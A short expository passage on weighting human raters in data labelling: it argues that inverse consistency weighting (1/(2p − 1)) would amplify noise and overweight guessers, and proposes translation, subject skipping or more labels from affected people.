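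To give everyone's settled view equal influence, developers would have to reverse consistency weighting and weight each rater by 1/(2p − 1). Each minority rater would then count about 1.4 times as much as a rater outside the minority. This would amplify noise and give infinite weight to someone who guesses. It would also be wrong for people with mixed feelings, whose changes of mind are part of their view. When slips come from language or unfamiliar subjects, it is better to translate the material, let people skip subjects they don't know, or collect more labels from the people affected.
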